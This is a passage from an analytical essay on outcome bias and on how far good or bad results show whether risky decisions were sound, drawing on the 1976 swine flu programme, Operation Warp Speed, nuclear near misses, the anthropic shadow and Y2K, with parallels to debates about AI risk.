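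Storing the vaccine costs almost the same as vaccinating at once, however, and small changes in the assumptions reverse their order. Doing nothing is cheapest if the chance of a pandemic is below about 5%, storage is cheapest between 5% and 9%, and vaccinating at once is cheapest above 9%. The advisers' private estimates covered all three ranges, so it mattered a great deal that they did not compare them. Even at 10%, storage is cheapest if side effects cost more than about $11 million, or if waiting would add less than $900 million to the cost of a pandemic.

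Schoenbaum and colleagues did not endorse the full programme either, because they found that at a probability of 10%, offering the vaccine to the entire population was not the best use of the money. A programme for adults aged 25 and over would be worth its cost if more than 59% of them accepted the vaccine. A Gallup poll published a month earlier had found that 53% of Americans intended to get it.

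### Paying for six vaccines at once

By May 2020 the pandemic had killed more than 80,000 Americans, so officials knew the threat was real, but they did not know whether a vaccine would work. No country had licensed one against a human coronavirus, and the fastest vaccine development until then, for mumps, had taken about four years. Companies normally wait for good trial results before they invest in large-scale production. The government could let them wait, back the most promising candidate, or back several and pay for manufacturing while the trials were still running.

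Operation Warp Speed took the last course, with a budget of about $10 billion at first and some $18 billion by the autumn. It supported six main candidates, two for each of three technologies. Officials expressed hopes more often than probabilities. Moncef Slaoui, the programme's chief scientist, was confident of a few hundred million doses by the end of the year. Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious-disease specialist, said in August that he hoped for a vaccine that was at least 75% effective and thought 98% effectiveness unlikely.

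A rough calculation shows why backing several candidates made sense. Suppose each had a one-in-three chance of success, which is close to the historical rate for vaccines entering clinical trials. If the six succeeded or failed independently, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − (2/3)⁶, or 91%. If the two candidates in each pair always succeeded or failed together, it would be 1 − (2/3)³, or 70%. Even that may be too high, because all six vaccines targeted the same protein on the virus and could have failed for the same reason. But if a vaccine would prevent $1 trillion of damage, spending $10 billion on it is worthwhile at any chance of success above 1%.

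Regulators authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later. Both were about 95% effective in trials. Their success makes it easy to forget the unsuccessful bets. The government committed up to $1.2 billion to AstraZeneca's vaccine and about $2 billion to one from Sanofi and GSK, but American regulators never authorised either. The original target was 300 million doses by the end of January 2021, and manufacturers had released about 64 million by then. Pfizer paid for its own trials, and the government agreed to pay for its doses on delivery, so its success is weaker evidence for the value of early public money than Moderna's is.

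If all six vaccines had failed, the decision to fund them would now look like a waste of $18 billion, but it would have been no worse a decision. Warp Speed paid for manufacturing early, but nobody outside a trial received a dose until regulators had seen the trial results, a safeguard the 1976 plan lacked. A Warp Speed for AI should likewise fund several approaches at once and require test results before release.

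### Experiments on judging by results

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, chest pain had forced a 55-year-old man to stop work. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

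The students had been told the risk was 8% in both versions, so the difference, unlike hindsight bias, did not depend on misjudging the odds. Across all the matched cases, a good outcome added 0.70 points. The effect appeared even though each student saw both versions of every case and could try to be consistent. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no but still showed the bias.

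A reader might suspect that a doctor whose patient died had missed something, so Baron and Hershey ran another experiment, with 40 people, on simple bets settled by a fair roulette wheel. In one bet, a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200 instead, they rated that choice at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

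Aiyer and colleagues repeated the bypass case in a preregistered online study of 692 people. Each person saw only one version, as usually happens outside a laboratory. The effect was large, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations. Among participants who said that outcomes should not count, it was 0.64, with a wide margin of error (0.21 to 1.08). The evidence for outcome bias is therefore stronger than the evidence for hindsight bias, where large replications disagree.

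The bias also affects what people want to do about an accident. *Producing effective and achievable safety strategies from adverse event investigations in healthcare* (Lea, 2025) describes an experiment with 212 participants, including members of the public, healthcare staff and safety experts. Each read about three hospital incidents and the findings of an investigation, in versions that differed only in the harm to the patient. When the patient fared worse, participants held the staff more responsible, and more of them chose punitive recommendations. Safety experts did so less than the others, but they were still affected.

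Some of this may be defensible. Baron and Hershey point out that "responsibility" can mean how much punishment someone deserves, and there are reasons to punish people more when they cause more harm. But participants in the hospital study were choosing recommendations to stop the incident from happening again. The causes were the same whether or not the patient was badly hurt, so this defence does not justify different remedies.

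Outcome bias can distort a decision before the outcome is known, because decision makers expect to be judged by it. A senior colleague warned Sencer how a stockpile would look if people died in a pandemic: "they made the vaccine, they put it in the refrigerator". David Mathews, the health secretary, thought that no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that a risk of 2% or 5% had seemed too low to act on. Both arguments favoured doing as much as possible, however unlikely a pandemic was.

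### What critics can fairly say about 1976

A fair criticism of the swine flu programme should still hold if the pandemic had come. This is the same test applied to Lawrence Mulloy's silence before the *Challenger* launch. Neustadt and Fineberg acknowledge that they selected their evidence with hindsight, but some of their criticisms pass this test.

The strongest criticism is that Sencer combined two decisions with different deadlines. Because of the egg supply, the government had to decide within two weeks whether to manufacture the vaccine, but it did not have to decide in March whether to inject anyone. At the meeting on 10 March, Russell Alexander, one of the advisers, asked at what point they would stop preparing to immunise everybody and store the vaccine instead. According to a *New York Times* reporter who was there, nobody answered. That is a later recollection, but Alexander also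 wrote to Sencer that spring that there was still time to be cautious if no significant outbreaks had appeared by September. No such outbreak had appeared when vaccination began on 1 October.

Sencer's staff had a serious argument against waiting. The vaccine took two weeks to protect people, while flu makes them ill within days and air travellers could carry it across the country. Edwin Kilbourne, a leading flu specialist who had wanted immediate vaccination, still defended that position in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, saying it rested on what science there was. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) argue that it is better to overreact than to do too little when lives are at stake, but they concede that starting vaccination because of Fort Dix alone is "worthy of serious question and debate".

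The danger of delay is a good reason to start vaccinating at the first sign of spread, but it doesn't explain why the officials never agreed what sign they were waiting for, or what they would do if it did not appear. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that Sencer could have specified a trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size. With the vaccine already made, the country would have kept most of its protection against a pandemic while it waited.

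The officials also exaggerated the risk as they passed it up the hierarchy. The advisers' 2–20% became a "strong possibility" in Sencer's memo. Two days later, Mathews wrote to the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". He treated a possible pandemic as certain and assumed it would be as deadly as the one in 1918, which few of the advisers expected. If the virus had a 10% chance of spreading, and a pandemic had a 10% chance of being that severe, the chance of both was 1%. Theodore Cooper, the government's top health official under Mathews, would not give Ford a probability, although he once offered "one to 99".

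Ford did ask a room of scientists for objections and, after a long silence, offered to hear doubts in private. One of the experts later regretted not telling him to wait until the threat was real. It is hard to fault Ford for trusting advice that looked unanimous, but Alexander was not in the room because nobody had invited him.

Another fair complaint is that officials prepared poorly for predictable trouble. Michael Hattwick, who ran the monitoring of side effects, expected some neurological complications and had Guillain-Barré syndrome on his list. But nobody worked out in advance what to do if a rare complication appeared and the pandemic did not. On 11 October three elderly people in Pittsburgh died soon after their injections, and nine states suspended vaccination. The CDC explained only then that, among people aged 70 to 74, about 10 to 12 in every 100,000 die on any given day, vaccinated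 or not, a figure it could have published in September.

### How much weight a result deserves

Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes can be evidence about a decision. After a space shuttle accident, for example, someone who does not know what the decision makers knew may reasonably suspect a bad decision. The same applies to an AI company that keeps its risk estimates private. Outsiders then have little except results to judge it by, and the company has weak grounds to object when they do so.

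The weight of a result depends on how much more likely it was after a poor decision than after a sound one:

odds of a poor decision afterwards = odds beforehand × P(result | poor) / P(result | sound).

Suppose that a sound adviser says 10% when the true chance of a pandemic is 10%, and an alarmist says 10% when the true chance is 2%. No pandemic follows 90% of the sound adviser's warnings and 98% of the alarmist's. The ratio is 1.09, so someone who gave a 50% chance that the adviser was an alarmist should raise it to 52% after seeing no pandemic. It would take about 27 such warnings in a row, all without a pandemic, to make the odds ten to one that the adviser was an alarmist. The absence of a pandemic in 1976 is therefore very weak evidence that the advisers got the risk wrong.

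A single result can be much more informative, as in the Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954, when the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The bomb's designers expected about 6 megatons and got 15. They had assumed that lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium in the fuel, would contribute almost nothing, but fast neutrons broke it apart and produced tritium, which added to the explosion. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, whose radio operator died that September.

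A yield two and a half times the forecast would have been extremely unlikely if the designers had understood the physics, so one explosion was enough to show that they had not. Whether they were careless depends on what they could have measured beforehand. The commanders are easier to criticise. On the night before the test, they heard that some of the winds had turned towards inhabited islands, and their decision to go ahead was poor even for the forecast yield of 6 megatons.

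Trinity, the first atomic bomb test, in July 1945, is at the other extreme. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, had asked whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere by making the nitrogen in the air fuse. They calculated that the heated air would lose energy through radiation faster than fusion could supply it, and they were right. But the atmosphere's survival is no evidence that they had been careful, since a guess that it would not burn would also have been right. Judging the decision to test requires checking which reactions they considered and how large a margin of safety they found. The best-known written version of the calculation dates from 1946, after the test.

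## Nuclear close calls and the argument that nothing has happened yet

One good result is weak evidence that a decision was sound, but a long run of them ought to count for more. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since August 1945, and many people conclude that the arrangements controlling these weapons are safe. d'Ambruoso (2021), in *Long Live the (Nuclear) Revolution*, points out that non-use has held across very different states, leaders and periods. On this view, fear of losing control limits nuclear crises, and the experience of a crisis teaches rivals to set up hotlines and seek better relations. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, notes that eight more states have built the bomb since 1945, and that nuclear-armed states have fought wars without using it.

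Critics reply that the record includes several near misses. Two of the best known took place on a Soviet submarine in 1962 and in a Soviet bunker in 1983.

### The submarine B-59

On 1 October 1962 four Soviet diesel submarines left their Arctic base for Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. On 27 October, the most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis, American ships and aircraft hunting one of them, B-59, dropped practice depth charges, small explosives meant as a signal to surface. B-59 had run down its batteries and surfaced that night. The Americans did not know about the nuclear torpedoes. Burr and Blanton (2002), in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, note that the US Navy was still unaware of them four days later, when it forced another submarine to surface.

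Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was on board. The National Security Archive (2022), a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, has translated his only known public statement about that night, made at a 1997 conference in Moscow. Arkhipov described aircraft passing 20–30 metres above the conning tower, powerful searchlights and more than 300 rounds of cannon fire. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, came up into this and was blinded and shocked. Arkhipov said that a commander could have instinctively ordered an emergency dive, and that once the submarine was under water, nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had been firing at it or around it. He did not say that Savitsky gave such an order, and he left out his own part in what followed.

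Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines, was more forthcoming in 2012. In his version, Savitsky thought war had begun and called for a dive and for the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, called the captain back and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

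Vadim Orlov, who led B-59's radio intercept team, placed the crisis earlier, while the submarine was still underwater. In his account, printed in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002), Savitsky shouted "We will die but we will sink them all". Savitsky then controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface.

American deck logs confirm the hunt, the practice charges and the surfacing. The evidence for the order is weaker. Two more of B-59's officers later supported the claim that Savitsky gave it, but they did not witness the exchange on the tower, and neither did Orlov or Ketov. The report the submarine commanders drafted in December 1962 does not mention any incident on B-59. The Archive takes the omission as a sign that the commanders wanted to keep the incident secret, which is plausible, since they tried to suppress the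 story for almost 40 years.

The popular version goes further than any of these witnesses did. Nautilus, a science magazine, says the other two senior officers wanted to fire and Arkhipov vetoed it. Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers* quotes the Archive's director, Thomas Blanton, telling reporters in 2002 that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world". Neither Ketov nor Orlov described a veto. Ketov partly credited a blocked stairway, and Orlov gave much of the credit to Savitsky's self-control.

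### Petrov's false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in the bunker near Moscow that monitored the Soviet early-warning satellites when the system reported an American missile launch and then four more. Earlier that month Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and relations with the United States were very tense. Petrov's orders were to pass such a warning up the chain of command, according to RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, but he reported a false alarm.

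Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives Stanislav Petrov's reasons for judging the alert false. He expected an American first strike to use a barrage of missiles, not five, and he distrusted the new satellites. He considered ground radar more reliable, and it showed nothing unusual. Radar would have picked up real missiles some minutes after the satellites did. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the satellites' sensors.

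People disagree mainly about what would have happened if Petrov had passed the warning on. His superiors might have ordered a counterattack. But according to RallyPoint's *Stanislav Petrov*, Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that nuclear retaliation requires several sources to confirm an attack. The mission had an obvious interest in making its country's forces look careful. Still, the radar screens were empty, so anyone who waited for radar to confirm the attack would have reached Petrov's conclusion. His decision was the last barrier to a counterattack only if his superiors would have acted on the satellite warning alone, and nobody can now test that.

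### What 81 clean years can support

Suppose that every year carries the same independent chance *r* of nuclear war. The probability of *n* years without one is then (1 − *r*)ⁿ. To find the highest risk that the record leaves reasonably open, set this probability to 5% and solve for *r*:

*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/81) ≈ 3.6%.

If the yearly risk had been higher than that, the world would have had less than a one-in-20 chance of getting through all 81 years.

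| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 clean years | Chance of a nuclear war in the next 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 5% |
| 1% | 44% | 39% |
| 2% | 19% | 64% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 84% |
| 5% | 1.6% | 92% |

The clean record is good evidence against a 5% yearly risk of nuclear war, but poor evidence for choosing between 1% and 0.1%, because it is only about twice as likely at the lower figure. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should now favour 0.1% by about two to one. The difference matters a great deal, since a 1% yearly risk implies a 39% chance of nuclear war within 50 years, compared with 5% for a yearly risk of 0.1%.

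The risk may have varied widely from year to year, which the assumption of constant risk ignores. *The Danger of False Peril* (Stigler, 2016) recalls that President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban crisis at "between one in three and even", but questions whether the danger was so great. Suppose Kennedy's lower figure was right for 1962 and the risk in each of the other 80 years was 0.1%. The chance of getting through all 81 years without nuclear war would still be 62%. The average risk would be about 0.5% a year, although no single year's risk would be close to that.

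A clean record therefore limits the total risk over the whole period, but not the risk in any particular year, including the next one. *The chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the danger has fallen over time. One reader replied that we may be undercounting close calls, because countries other than the United States are slower to release their documents. For example, a list of close calls drawn up in 1990 would have left out B-59.

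The argument that no catastrophe has happened yet rests on a far shorter record for AI than for nuclear weapons. Four years without a catastrophe would be compatible with a yearly risk of up to 53%.

### Why near misses can make people bolder

Years without a disaster also affect how people behave. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and both ratings differed clearly from that of the manager who failed. In a summary for *Management Insights* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley add that participants thought managers deserved promotion more after a near miss than after a failure, even though the decisions were the same. This is another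 example of outcome bias, since participants gave the manager credit for good luck.

In a second set of studies, people who knew of earlier near misses chose a riskier option more often than people who did not. Participants felt safer after a near miss, but they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley therefore found that the riskier choices did not fit well with a reasonable inference from the near misses that the hazard was less dangerous than it seemed. They think NASA's staff came to feel safer in a similar way about the foam that kept hitting the shuttle.

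The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counteracted this effect and encouraged them to take precautions. The pattern held among people with different levels of expertise and for decisions about evacuating a house before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water.

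If a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a city, residents may conclude that their city is safe or that they had a narrow escape. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls a near miss "resilient" when people take it the first way and "vulnerable" when they take it the second, and stresses that the same event can often be taken either way. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015), Dillon and Tinsley found that people who heard about a harmless near miss took fewer precautions, partly because they became more optimistic. Their general appetite for risk stayed the same.

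These experiments all come from one small group of researchers, and none involved nuclear weapons, but they suggest why officials might draw the wrong lesson from the Petrov incident. Officials could accurately describe it as a human catching a machine's mistake or as a warning system reporting five missiles that did not exist, but the first description is much more reassuring.

Tinsley has since written that many, if not most, man-made disasters follow near misses. That is a good reason to investigate near misses but, as with Barry Turner's 85 disasters, it does not show how often near misses lead to disaster.

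### Luck or safeguards

The political scientist Scott Sagan examined accidents and false warnings in the American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He argued that such complicated organisations cannot rule out serious accidents, and that adding safeguards can create new ways for things to go wrong. Benoît Pelopidas warned in *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017) that overconfidence in our ability to control nuclear weapons is itself a danger. An earlier report he co-wrote for Chatham House, a British international affairs institute, found that individuals had prevented disaster on several occasions, often by disobeying protocol. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, credited "plain dumb luck" for the peaceful end of the Cuban missile crisis.

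By contrast, Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, reviewed 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and concluded that the people in charge of the weapons had, with rare exceptions, behaved prudently, and that most of the incidents were a long way from nuclear war.

Counting incidents does not tighten the upper bound on the annual risk of nuclear war. If each of Tertrais's 49 cases had the same independent chance of leading to war, the absence of a war puts a 95% upper bound of about 5.9% on that chance. With about 0.6 cases a year, the annual bound is roughly 3.6%, the same as the bound calculated from the number of years without nuclear war. A longer list of harmless incidents would raise the estimated number of incidents per year but lower the bound on each one's chance of leading to war, leaving the annual bound unchanged. A better estimate has to come from the details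 of the incidents.

Much of the disagreement is about how to classify human judgement. Tertrais regards a careful officer as part of a system that works, while the Chatham House researchers think an officer who averts disaster by ignoring his orders shows that the system failed and the world was lucky that he was on duty. A useful test is whether the thing that stopped an incident would probably be there the next time.

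The false alarm of 9 November 1979 passes this test. Data from a simulated Soviet attack had got into an American missile warning system. Chatham House's *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (2016) explains that the North American air defence command checked the warning against a separate radar network and found nothing. Another crew could have made the same check on another night. The blocked stairway on B-59 fails the test, if Ketov was right about it. Arkhipov's presence largely fails it too, since the other submarines sailed without him.

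It is harder to say whether Petrov's case shows a safeguard working or luck. The Soviet system put a trained officer between the satellites and the high command, presumably so that he could use his judgement, but his orders were to pass warnings on. Petrov later told the BBC that he thought a colleague would have raised the alarm. A military can test how often officers recognise a false alarm by running realistic drills without telling the crews that they are drills. If 95 officers out of 100 recognise it, their judgement is a safeguard, but if only 40 do, it was mostly luck that someone like Petrov was on shift that night.

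Counting how many alarms got past each barrier also helps, but it requires a full list that includes the routine ones. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported in 1980 that, over 18 months, the American warning system had produced some 3,700 minor alarms and about 150 more serious ones, four of which put bomber and missile crews on higher alert. About one alarm in 25 became serious, and about one in 37 of those led to a higher alert. This is what one would expect if the safeguards were working, since far more alarms should have reached the later stages if mainly luck had prevented war.

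Those figures support Tertrais on American technical failures in fairly calm periods. They are less reassuring about a crisis, when commanders already expect an attack and several checks may fail for the same reason. They also don't cover a submarine captain out of contact with Moscow. On present evidence, safeguards explain well why the 1979 alarm did not escalate, while the outcome on B-59 looks much more like luck.

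### The anthropic shadow

A more philosophical objection to relying on a clean record is that nobody would be here to count a catastrophe that had killed everyone. Observers can exist only in a history without extinction, so their past may contain fewer catastrophes than the true risk would lead them to expect. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the *anthropic shadow* in a 2010 paper of that name. They were thinking mainly of natural hazards such as asteroid impacts and the largest volcanic eruptions.

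Their simplest model has one possible catastrophe, which happens with probability *P* and, if it happens, kills everyone with probability *Q*. Among histories that still contain observers, the share with a catastrophe in the past is

*P*(1 − *Q*) / (1 − *PQ*).

If *P* is 50% and *Q* is 90%, this comes to 9%, so observers who estimated the risk from how often histories like theirs contain a catastrophe would put it far too low. If *Q* is only 10%, it comes to 47%, close to the true 50%. The anthropic shadow is therefore large only for events that almost always kill everyone. Most nuclear wars would probably leave many survivors, especially wars with only a few weapons, so the shadow can explain very little of why the 81-year record contains no nuclear war of any size.

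Teruji Thomas raises a more basic objection in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), rejecting the comparison with survivorship bias. A clean record can be informative even if nobody could have observed a different one, as an invented example shows. Imagine 1,000 safe worlds with a yearly extinction risk of 0.1% and 1,000 dangerous worlds with a risk of 5%. After 81 years, about 922 of the safe worlds and 16 of the dangerous ones still have inhabitants. All of these inhabitants see a clean record, but because 98% of the surviving worlds are safe, any of them can reasonably conclude that their own world is probably safe.

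The philosopher John Leslie made a similar point with a story about a firing squad. If many marksmen all fire at a prisoner and miss, he could not have observed any other result, but he should still suspect that they meant to miss.

Defenders of the anthropic shadow can reply that this treats our existence as evidence, when we should take it as given. The reply is weak for the nuclear age, because the people alive in 1945 already existed, whatever the risk later turned out to be, and might not have survived it. It is more plausible for asteroid impacts in the distant past, because if one had wiped out our early ancestors, no one would ever have existed to study the craters.

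## The Year 2000 bug and other warnings remembered as false alarms

On 1 January 2000 the world's computers mostly kept working, after years of warnings that many would fail. As with the 81 years without nuclear war, people draw opposite conclusions from this. Some think the Year 2000 bug, or Y2K, was a scare that consultants exploited for money, while others think programmers fixed the bug just in time. The first view has made Y2K a popular precedent among people who think fears about AI are overblown.

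### The missing century

When computer storage was expensive, programmers saved space by writing years with two digits, so that 1965 became 65. They did not expect their programs to last until the end of the century. *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, by the software engineer Martyn Thomas (2017), gives an early example of the result. In 1992 Mary Bandar of Winona, Minnesota, who was 104, received an invitation to join a class of four-year-olds because her year of birth appeared as 88, and 92 − 88 = 4.

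From 2000, this error would affect every subtraction across the turn of the century. A loan made in 1999 and due in 2000 would run for 00 − 99 = −99 years, and a program that sorted records by date would treat the newest as the oldest. Some programmers also didn't realize that 2000 was a leap year, because they knew that century years usually aren't leap years but didn't know the exception for those divisible by 400.

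To repair a program, programmers had to find every date in it. They could then expand the years to four digits or use a cheaper method called windowing, in which the program reads, say, 00 to 79 as 2000 to 2079 and 80 to 99 as 1980 to 1999. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, cites a US Commerce Department estimate that American spending came to about $100 billion. Worldwide estimates included $320 billion from a research firm and $500 billion from a *Newsweek* journalist. These figures are rough because organisations had no common method and many allowed a dollar per line of code. Some of the money also bought new computers that organisations would have needed soon anyway.

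Forecasts of the damage varied even more. According to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*, the committee's chairman, Senator Robert Bennett, said in June 1998 that he did not know whether to expect "a bump in the road" or a worldwide recession.

### What broke

Bennett's committee collected reports of failures from dozens of countries. A ground station for American spy satellites failed, a court in Bari, Italy, lost its data for 1999, and 800 slot machines in Delaware shut down. In the Russian far east, 8,900 people lost their heating when a boiler pump stopped. The committee could not check every report or be sure that Y2K was the cause, but it found no serious disruption anywhere.

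The list is certainly incomplete, because companies and governments preferred to fix problems without announcing them. Thirty-two countries, including Britain and Germany, officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had described some there. The committee said that business systems malfunctioned at more than 15% of small firms in France. If so many firms had trouble and hardly anyone else noticed, most of the faults were probably cheap to fix.

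### Italy, small firms and a university

The economist John Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, argues that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted. For most systems he would have preferred "fix on failure", which means repairing faults after they appear, as people do with ordinary software bugs. He had made this case in the Australian press in 1999, so his view does not depend on hindsight.

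Quiggin's best evidence comes from countries and organisations that did little to prepare. Italy's national Y2K body first met in February 1999, and Italian repairs covered only critical systems. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year, but no serious trouble followed. Many small businesses and schools in English-speaking countries had also made few preparations and reopened in January with few problems.

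Experts badly overestimated one danger, the failure of embedded chips, which are the small processors inside lifts, pumps and other machines. In late 1998 and early 1999 they expected 2–3% of these chips to fail. The Senate committee found that by the last quarter of 1999, tests pointed to a rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower.

A survey of the University of Cambridge is more informative than comparisons between countries, because it covers individual machines. Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher there, reported the results in *The Millennium Bug* on 11 December 1999, before anyone knew the outcome. He had earlier taken the threat seriously. In 1998 he put the chance of serious national disruption at about 5% and the chance of no measurable economic damage at only 20%. The bug had also influenced his decision in 1996 to buy a secluded house with a well.

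The university had more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges, which did everything from treating patients to running particle accelerators and housing students. Staff listed their systems and checked the important ones. Most were fine, and most of the rest only needed someone to reset the date by hand in January. Staff had to replace a few, including two electronic door-entry systems, though a locksmith could have swapped one of those for an ordinary lock in half an hour. Anderson found no unpatchable system that would have caused a catastrophe if the university had ignored it until the new year.

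That finding excludes the systems that manufacturers had already patched, which included all the major equipment with a Y2K fault. It therefore shows that customers gained little from adding their own checks to the manufacturers' repairs, but not what would have happened without those repairs.

### Faults that testing found

The case for prevention rests on faults that engineers found before they could do harm. Thomas, who led the consulting firm Deloitte's international Y2K work and so had a stake in its reputation, quotes several examples from a UN-backed Y2K centre. In 1997 Chrysler set the clocks at a car plant forward to 31 December 1999, and the security system would not let anyone in or out. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that about 83 used dates, of which about three (4%) had faults.

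Even three faults among 832 controllers could have mattered, because Kraft would have had to destroy any food it could not be sure it had cooked properly. The tests found about one fault for every 280 controllers, so they were worth doing if one unplanned stoppage cost more than testing that many.

On 31 December 1996, a date fault shut down an aluminium smelter, damaging equipment and delaying production for a long time. It was the 366th day of a leap year, and the smelter's control program subtracted 366 from 366 and got zero, but it accepted only positive numbers. Staff at a sister plant in Tasmania heard about this in time and switched to manual control. This was a leap-year fault, not a two-digit-year fault, but it shows how a warning can make fixing on failure much cheaper.

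Defenders of the repairs also answer the Italian evidence by noting that countries that started late could use patches and testing tools that others had already paid for, and that multinational companies repaired their own offices abroad. Many operators kept extra staff on duty or set their clocks back. Quiggin objects that if copying was so easy, Australia could have copied too, and that patches could not have replaced the device-by-device checks that experts had called essential. This is a good argument against the more exhaustive checks, but Italy could install the patches only after someone had written them.

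The committee's list suggests that the patches mattered. Some shops that had not installed a free upgrade to their card-payment software charged customers twice. A trucking firm in Portland that had skipped an upgrade could not open its accounts. In Kazakhstan, lifts and air conditioning failed in government buildings that lacked the manufacturer's upgrade. None of these faults caused a disaster. The list leaves out everyone who skipped an upgrade and had no trouble, so it cannot show how often skipping one led to a failure.

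### Data that would separate the two readings

Repaired systems should have worked in January 2000 whether the bug was a hoax or the repairs succeeded, so the quiet in well-prepared countries is almost no evidence for either reading. A useful study would compare repaired and unrepaired copies of the same software doing the same job. Investigators would need to know how many copies in each group failed, how long they were out of action, and how the cost of those failures compared with the cost of repairs beforehand. They would also need to find out whether suppliers would have written the patches without the public alarm.

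Nobody gathered such data systematically. Quiggin complains that Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion and then accounted for it in a 17-page report with no analysis of costs and benefits. He blames the incentives managers faced. A manager who recommended waiting could save the company some money but risked blame, and perhaps a lawsuit, if anything broke, while one who recommended a full repair could credit the repair if nothing went wrong. Officials faced a similar imbalance in 1976, when they feared that people would die of swine flu while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator.

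The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Twenty-five years later, Quiggin, in *Y2K*, still defends fix on failure for most systems but makes an exception for critical ones that depended on correct dates. Anderson describes a bank that had to spend a fortune repairing its accounting software. The evidence supports repairing systems like that one but not checking every fax machine. How much of the $100 billion went to each kind of work is unknown. Y2K is therefore a poor example of either a groundless warning or an averted catastrophe.

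### From old fears to AI

Y2K is one of many warnings remembered as false alarms. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen traces the fear of our own inventions back to the myth of Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods. Similarly, in that year's Munk Debate on AI, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that Socrates had opposed writing, that the Catholic Church had opposed the printing press and that people had thought rail passengers would not be able to breathe at 50 km/h. He also cited Pessimists Archive, a website that collects old newspaper warnings about new technologies. When the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio argued that AI was unprecedented because it could design improved copies of itself, LeCun replied that people had said the same about computers 50 years earlier.

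In its strongest form, this argument is about how much evidence a warning provides, which depends on how much more likely the warning is if the technology is dangerous than if it is safe. If people respond to nearly every new technology with alarm, a warning changes the odds of danger very little. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10% of technologies prove dangerous, and that people issue grave warnings about all of these and 80% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 technologies, 100 dangerous ones and 720 safe ones would attract warnings, so 88% of the warnings would be false alarms.

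Even then, a technology that attracts a warning has a 12% chance of being dangerous, slightly more than the 10% we started with. The poor record of warnings is a reason to give them little weight, but not evidence that a technology is safe. Anyone who argues from "people always panic" to "AI is safe" also needs a low estimate of the danger from another source, such as the base rate for technologies like AI or the details of how AI works.

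Critics object more directly that these lists suffer from survivorship bias, because they include only technologies that turned out safe. The lists leave out passenger airships and the pesticides that proved as harmful as people had feared. Such a list can show only that people overestimated the risks of technologies that turned out safe. Applying this to AI assumes that AI will turn out safe too, which is what the argument was meant to prove.

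This objection shows that the lists are not good evidence of how often warnings fail, but it does not show that warnings usually come true. Someone could select technologies by a fair rule, find that most grave warnings about them did not come true, and make the same argument without circularity. The lists can also help estimate how often safe technologies attract warnings, because every entry is a safe technology that did. But that estimate also requires a count of the safe technologies that nobody feared, and those will not appear in an archive of alarming newspaper cuttings.

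Technologies said to have "turned out safe" have several different histories. The fear that rail passengers would be unable to breathe at 50 km/h was wrong, but early railways killed many people in collisions and became much safer after governments required better brakes and signals. The Church was right that printing would weaken its control over doctrine, although most people today are glad that it did. Andreessen accepts that fire can burn down cities, but he claims that the benefits of technology far exceed the harms. Old predictions that failed are not much help in testing that claim.

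Engineers and lawmakers may well make AI safe, as they did with railways, but that possibility is a reason to act on warnings rather than dismiss them.

### Only the warnings that proved right

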